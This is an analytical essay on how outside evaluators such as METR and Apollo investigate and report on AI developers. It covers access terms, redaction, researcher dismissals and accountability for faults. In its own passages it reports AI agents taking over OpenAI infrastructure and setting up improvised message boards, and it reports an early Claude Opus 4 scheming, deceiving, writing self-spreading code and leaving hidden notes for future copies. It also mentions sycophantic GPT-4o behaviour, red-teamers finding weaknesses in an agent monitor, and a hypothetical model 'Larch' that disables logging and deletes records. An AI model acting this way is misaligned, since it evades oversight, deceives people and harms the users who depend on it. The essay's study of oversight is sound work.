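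More time would have helped, since the team did not manage to read much of the analysis from some of its own searches. A different model might also have helped. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the team could have used a model from another company and said the report left this unclear.

### How independent was it?

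OpenAI describes the investigation as independent. One LessWrong commenter replied that no other industry would call it that, because OpenAI could redact the text and the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation companies' systems even though those companies also have intellectual property to protect.

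Some of the sharpest criticism came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's own organisation, Redwood Research. He said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

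The investigators were more positive. They wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent", that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and that there was great value in bringing in outsiders while the company was still working out what had happened. In a footnote, they said they had been aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

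The investigators have a good case on the seven questions. OpenAI supplied data that made the report longer and more alarming, which a company that wanted only to be cleared would not have done. But the critics are right about who chose the questions. An inquiry into the Nimrod on similar terms could have established how the fire started, but could not have asked who signed the safety case. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI to learn how its staff and safeguards performed.

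METR's own proposal, published the day before the agreement, would take investigations further. It calls for independent researchers to lead the investigation of a serious incident, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| | What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
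| Models | Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, with just over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of the training data for similar incidents, and ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
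| Remedies | A judgment on whether the planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |

METR had also allowed for a narrower first investigation that could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report fits that description well. Its terms are much easier to defend if a fuller investigation follows. The closest to that so far is an assessment OpenAI announced in November, in which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that include access to checkpoints and records from that run. This would let METR study training directly, but the assessment covers the run, not the July incident. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed.

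### The dismissal of METR's main contact

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

According to Korbak, OpenAI said the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, but it gave this reason only verbally and did not specify what was said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who was working with other companies on preserving that ability, reports being told of too much contact with outside safety organisations. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni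 had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the stated reason in her case was access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three people it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had disclosed in their letter. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It gave no further details, saying that it generally keeps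 employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence. The researchers have described what they were told but cannot show that the reasons were a pretext, and OpenAI has not shown what the researchers did. METR, which might know whether Korbak passed on anything improper, declined to comment. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job is to explain confidential systems to outsiders could break a rule in good faith, and a company could have a legitimate grievance and still handle it in a way that frightens everyone else.

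#### What a named contact does

The August investigation shows how much work such a contact has to do. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so someone inside had to understand their questions, know where the answers might be and get other people to produce them. The investigators spent much of the second visit finding out how OpenAI had built the datasets. Without inside help, they would have had more trouble telling whether the agents had been inactive or records were missing.

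The report also left some questions open that METR might want to raise later. For example, the investigators never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. A colleague could take over such questions, but would need to know what METR had already asked and what OpenAI had promised to provide. In its public statement, OpenAI did not name a replacement for Korbak, but said that many of its researchers already work productively with outside organisations, so the knowledge may be spread more widely than Korbak's title suggests.

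#### What staff may share

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls good rules on this a key early test of the company's promises. OpenAI says its policies were already clear. Even so, telling an investigator how a dataset was made could be a routine answer or a leak of trade secrets, depending on the level of detail. If staff withhold details to be safe, outsiders won't know what they have missed.

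OpenAI has since published a protocol for conversations between its employees and the four outside organisations it has invited in, as part of *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November). Apollo Research, one of the four, has described its own terms in more detail. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

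Apollo's terms would have affected the August report. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's team that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. The team would have needed an attestation or its own proof to include this. OpenAI had already described the earlier boards in public, so it would have had little reason to refuse an attestation, but a less widely known fact might have been left out.

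Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. The rule protects staff by making clear which conversations are allowed, but it offers little to employees who want to warn an assessor without the company knowing, as some may after October.

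## Do an evaluator's findings reach the people who decide?

An evaluator's access to a model and its developers achieves little unless the findings reach someone who can change, delay or withdraw the model. Whether they do depends on who hears the findings, who may publish them and who has to act on them. An agreement can settle one of these points and leave the others open. For example, an evaluator may be free to publish but have no way to make the developer respond, or a developer may act on a private warning that the public never hears about.

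### Two warnings from 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the good test results. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an account published on 2 May, it said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

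These testers were part of OpenAI's own review process, so no outside evaluator was involved. The people deciding on the launch heard their doubts in time but gave more weight to numbers that measured something else. OpenAI later promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

Apollo Research gave Anthropic a much more definite warning that spring, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying that version, publicly or inside the company. However, many of the test scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the model's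 efforts would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic said the early version had a bug, which it had since fixed. It released a later version on 22 May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the system card. The warning had reached the right people, and they had changed the model. But the assurance that the released version was better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. The public could read Apollo's objection and Anthropic's answer but could not tell whether the answer satisfied Apollo.

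Apollo had two advantages over the GPT-4o testers. It made an explicit recommendation, which is harder to ignore than a feeling, and it tested an early version, when there was still time for changes. Two cases are too few to show how much either advantage mattered. In both, the company alone decided how to respond to the warning.

### From company approval to redaction

An evaluator that cannot make a developer act can still tell the public what it found, if its agreement allows that. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A company with the right to approve reports can suppress a bad result. It can also get gentler wording from an evaluator who wants the report published, which is probably the more common danger.

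METR could tell the public more when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot report in 2025, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. It tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on evidence readers could not see, and it commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Its follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its staff. The following spring, METR (2026) similarly reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix explaining how its reviews differed.

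For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR prepared a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without a public announcement at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. If a company had withdrawn because it disliked its private report, readers would not have known. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did this, but the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw, so such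 a right could make the industry look safer than it is.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions.

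The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But both measures would have drawbacks. Employees would be less likely to speak frankly with a colleague watching, and an evaluator confined to one company would find it harder to tell which of its practices were unusual.

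On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Not seeing the architecture could matter for safety if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A day earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

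The arrangement with METR is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. The table sets them beside METR's earlier terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of METR's earlier evaluations | Varied | The company had to approve the report | Anything, since it could withhold approval |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | The most capable internal models and non-public information about their use and monitoring | METR, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself |
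| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve the report | Anything, since it can withhold approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluator | Material it redacts, but the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what an employee on a risk team sees | The evaluator | Narrowly defined material, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |

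The right to challenge a redaction is an improvement. METR can't reveal what Anthropic removed, but it can tell readers that the removal was unjustified, which gives Anthropic a reason not to redact material that is merely embarrassing. METR said it would openly describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

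The first tier offers much less. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Anthropic has a sensible reason to start with limited trust, since a new evaluator may not know what is confidential or how the company's systems work. But SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic must approve the text and will then decide whether to promote SecureBio. Even a scrupulous evaluator would feel some pressure in that position. The pressure is strongest for newcomers, whose lack of an established relationship with Anthropic might otherwise make them valuable to it.

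### What eleven weeks at Anthropic produced

METR's most ambitious use of deep access so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It examines whether AI is speeding up AI development, which could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. The study overlapped with the embedded arrangement but was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It therefore shows what an evaluator can learn from extensive internal data, but it does not test the third tier's publication rules.

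METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents on research done by AI. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide but predefined range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

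Judging from all the evidence, METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main statistical result behind this estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

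Outsiders could not have produced this estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times acceleration Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these models, whose training runs finished between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have seen steady progress apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration before it saw the data.

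The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October, with a very uncertain estimate of about 80%. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant rather than leaving it to do research alone. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

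METR may also have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look more dramatic. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, but it was not confident in that conclusion. As in the Hugging Face investigation, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

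#### What readers could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

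This left the public with a conclusion but much less of the reasoning. METR accepted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This was a bigger problem because much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about it, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together. Another competent team could have reached a noticeably different estimate from the same data.

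McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. The company decided not to reveal exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. McCandlish called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

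The safety reason is good, at least for the details of training methods. But it covers much the same material as the commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. The incentive to protect trade secrets was also unusually strong, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

Neither reason prevents the company from showing the full report to more people in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should ask for it, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could examine the same data under the same restrictions and publish only whether it agreed. Either step would help clarify the ambiguous evidence without giving competitors anything to copy.

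#### What Anthropic had told the public

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. It had read the public report, a private version and other non-public data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

METR had raised a related problem six months earlier, when it reviewed the February risk report. It objected that Anthropic was relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that substantial acceleration could happen at an earlier stage than the one Anthropic was considering. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had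 made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

That statement does not directly contradict METR's estimate of a doubling, because Anthropic was describing how much AI helped in August, while METR was comparing the overall pace in October with that of earlier years. METR's criticism depends on internal data that readers can't examine, but it is about the most useful thing an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. METR compared what Anthropic knew with what the company had published, and found that the published version understated the acceleration.

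#### Who has to act on it

The finding reached someone with authority. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy links the company's safety measures to what its models can do. He responded publicly on the day of publication, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

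Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the study and the policy's text, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra can say so in public, but Anthropic makes the official decision. Anthropic also wrote the policy and holds the evidence that it redacted. During the study, Amodei had called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's findings make that appeal look more urgent, but METR had no power to make any company slow down.

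### What OpenAI has arranged since

OpenAI has also given outsiders more access. On 22 October METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Such findings are comparatively easy to deliver to someone who can act on them, because the team that runs the monitors can fix the weaknesses and ask the testers to try again. Nobody below the chief executive is so clearly responsible for acting on a conclusion that the company's research is accelerating dangerously.

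In October, a month before it announced its embedded assessments, OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This permission is weaker than the right METR has at Anthropic, because readers who learn only that something important is missing can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it. Apollo's right to report a refused attestation partly makes up for this. The embedded assessments are too recent to judge by their results.

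OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on what evaluators can see and publish. As far as public accounts show, the announced terms don't require either company to delay a release or even to answer a finding by a certain date. A written reply to each recommendation, like the one OpenAI gave its gpt-oss reviewers, would not give an evaluator a veto, and it would be a small burden on a developer compared with opening its offices.

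### Does access through goodwill weaken independence?

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without the free model use that companies provide. But it can't study a company's unreleased models and internal data unless the company gives it access.

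METR acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships influenced the design of the exercise, including the right to leave silently. It also affected smaller decisions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it would resist, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

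Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but leaving out the comparisons between companies is a greater loss. A government or business customer would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best, and METR was one of the few organisations that had seen enough to form a view. Readers also can't tell how many redactions METR would have contested if it had not needed the companies to invite it back.

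One reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." That is broadly right, though the balance has probably shifted since the Hugging Face break-in. A company that wants to reassure the public or investors now gains something from a respected outsider's report, and would lose some of that benefit if the outsider left and explained why. Under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, a company could leave silently. An evaluator would have more leverage if it reserved the right to leave publicly.

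METR's record suggests that goodwill has not stopped it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. It found Anthropic's February argument inadequate and its August report understated, and Anthropic continued to expand METR's access. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is a weaker test of METR's independence, since a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that it is moving twice as fast. Any loss of independence is more likely to affect what METR chooses not to contest or compare, which outsiders would have trouble detecting.

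Companies also influence findings by choosing their evaluators. Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access on 9 September, while its refusal to submit its newest model to the British institute was in the news, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). METR may well have been better suited to the questions Anthropic wanted answered, but Anthropic made that choice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

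More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter supporting minimum conditions for this work. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In late September President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page accord with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories did not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

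## Who is answerable when a fault passes both developer and evaluator?

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish can still miss the same fault as the developer. Suppose this happens with Larch, the imaginary model introduced earlier. During training, an engineer notices that Larch sometimes switches off a logging tool that slows its work. The engineer repairs the tool and tells nobody outside the team. Two months later, an evaluator asks in a questionnaire whether Larch has ever interfered with monitoring. The employee answering it asks two colleagues, neither of whom has heard of a case, and writes that the company knows of none. The evaluator sees nothing suspicious in two weeks of testing, relies on the answer and reports low risk. A launch committee reads the report and approves the release. That spring, an agent running on Larch turns off the logs at a freight company and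 deletes shipping records that nobody can restore.

Everyone involved has a defence. Nobody asked the engineer, the employee answered honestly, the evaluator disclosed in an appendix that it had not checked the developer's answers, and the committee had an outside report.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group, distort what responsibility means.

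The alternative is to examine each person's part, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains how. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was neither deliberate nor negligent. Managers can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Larch's launch committee did not know about the logging tool, but if it knew that staff had rushed the questionnaire before a launch, it should have expected some wrong answers.

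Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. The evaluator may be right that any other evaluator would have accepted the developer's answer, but each of the others could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. No single person caused the loss of the freight company's records, but one identifiable employee asked only two colleagues, and one evaluator put an important limitation in an appendix.

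This method finds more people responsible than one might expect, but Thompson acknowledges that their individual faults can add up to much less than the harm. Asking two colleagues instead of ten, for example, is a small failing, and so is a badly placed caveat.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the four barriers to accountability in her original essay. One is many hands, and another is treating bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. The third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is software companies using their terms of service to keep ownership of a product while denying liability for it. Larch's developer could try all of these. It could call the behaviour a quirk of training, let the newspapers write about a rogue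 AI, and point to the terms the freight company accepted when it signed up.

Cooper and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which one party has an enforceable duty to answer to another. A working arrangement therefore has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the Larch case, the weak point is "to whom", because the evaluator owes its client an explanation but the freight company was never party to their agreement.

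### Responsibility gaps

None of this depends on how Larch works, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machine learning creates a further difficulty. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control, and controlling a machine requires knowing what it will do. Normally the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the device behaves. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

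No manufacturer can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it operates. In Matthias's example, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the operator did not choose it. This is a responsibility gap, where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Society must either live with the gap or stop using such machines, and Matthias considered stopping unrealistic.

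The argument applies to Larch, but less strongly. Unlike the elevator, a model such as Larch usually stops learning from its users once a version is final, so the developer can test the version it sells, though it still cannot list everything that version might do. The bigger difference is that somebody had seen this fault. Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. The system card and the answers to the evaluator are the closest thing Larch has to a manual, and they left out something the engineer knew. If nobody had seen Larch touch a logging tool, a responsibility gap would be much harder to rule out.

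Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps, and that learning machines did not create it. Large bureaucracies and companies already produced harms for which no individual was to blame. AI adds new versions of the problem and makes systems harder to explain. The authors distinguish four gaps:

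| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly be blamed for the harm | Each person involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The committee can only cite the evaluator's report, and the evaluator can only cite the developer's answer |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A city uses Larch to allocate housing, and the private developer will not say why it went wrong |
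| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The engineer repairs the tool without realising that others need to know |

The active responsibility gap matters most for handovers because it exists before anyone is hurt. It can arise because an engineer doesn't know that reporting the behaviour is part of the job, in which case clearer instructions would help. An engineer may also know this but be afraid of delaying the launch. Instructions would then do little unless the engineer also had enough time and was protected from the people applying the pressure.

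Gaps in culpability also cause practical problems. People who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

#### Are the gaps only missing duties?

Some philosophers deny that technology can create a responsibility gap. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that the idea misrepresents how technology develops and what responsibility is. Societies already have ways of holding people responsible for things they could not control. Under strict liability, for example, a company may have to pay for harm even if it took every precaution. Johnson also discusses others who argue that answering for a dangerous product is part of being an engineer. On this view, if nobody is answerable for Larch, it is because nobody assigned the duty, and people can correct that.

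Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and walk away, and the parents can demand an explanation and an acknowledgement. Kiener concludes that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. When the harm involves an AI system instead of a driver, many people can meet both conditions, including the software engineers and the team that tested the system for unusual situations.

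Larch's developer clearly meets both conditions. The evaluator contributed to the release, so whether it is answerable depends on whether it had an obligation to protect the people who would later use Larch, or only agreed to run some tests and report the results to its client. A contract may settle this legally, but it is less clear that it can do so morally.

Under Kiener's answer, the freight company can question several people, but nobody has to pay. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. Assigning a duty also does not establish how much care it requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against philosophers who compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Engineers broadly know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but evaluators have less guidance. Charnock and colleagues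 mention one attempt at a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access", but that condition leaves open how hard an evaluator should try to check a developer's answer.

Johnson is right about most of the Larch case. If the developer had made someone responsible for searching its records before answering the questionnaire, that person would probably have found the engineer's observation. A fault that nobody could reasonably have found is a harder case. No assignment of duties would have caught it, so society can only decide in advance who bears the loss.

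Thompson recommends making specific people responsible for the design of the organisation itself. They would watch for weaknesses such as badly prepared answers, have the power to change the process or recommend changes, and be answerable if they did not. Thompson notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, though with more precise duties. These people need both independence and detailed knowledge of the organisation, which are hard to combine because people learn most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there. METR's dependence on developers' goodwill is a version of the same problem.

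### Why a second check can make things worse

Adding people without precise duties can backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security. Redundancy, which means having a spare in case one part fails, works well for components that fail independently, but people know about each other and adjust their behaviour.

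Suppose a careful safety reviewer catches 90% of faults. If a second reviewer is equally careful and the two miss faults independently, only 1% of faults (10% of 10%) get past both, so together they catch 99%. Now suppose each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60%. Then 16% of faults (40% of 40%) get past both, so together they catch 84%, which is fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

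These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much two reviewers can relax before they do no better than one. Two equally good, independent reviewers beat one who catches 90% of faults as long as each catches more than about 68%. If both slip from 90% to 70%, they still catch 91% together. If only one slips, to 60%, they catch 96%. A second reviewer is usually worth having unless both relax a great deal, as the manufacturer's customer and its independent adviser did with the Nimrod safety case.

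Sagan's own example had less drastic effects at first, because a second guard still helped and the decline started with the third. Bunn (2004), a nuclear security researcher, reports in a reply titled *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's model started with one guard who was 75% effective. Each additional guard made every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If the guards' failures are independent, two guards would be 84% effective together, three 83%, four 76%, five 56% and six 0%.

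Bunn shows that if each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 points, the total rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, it soon approaches 100%. Nobody had published data that could show which curve was right. Adding people can also improve each person's performance. Guards who might run away if they expected to be outgunned may stand and fight as part of a larger force. A developer's staff might likewise answer a questionnaire more carefully if they expect the evaluator to check the answers. In the Larch case the evaluator had no way to check, so this benefit was weak.

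#### Shared blind spots

Reviewers can work as hard as ever and still miss the same faults. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. One example is Ariane 5, whose two guidance units ran the same faulty code.

If the two careful reviewers in the earlier example each catch 90% of faults, but the documents they both use lack the information needed to find 8% of all faults, then each catches 90 of the 92 visible faults in every hundred. If they work independently, together they miss almost none of the visible faults, but they can't catch more than 92% of the total. The second reviewer adds only about two percentage points instead of nine, and a third or fourth would add almost nothing. These figures are also illustrative.

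Larch's developer and evaluator appear to have made two judgments, but on monitoring both relied on the same employee's answer. Another evaluator given that answer would probably have reached the same conclusion, but talking to the engineer could have changed it. An evaluator that fills gaps in its own tests with the developer's scores takes a similar risk.

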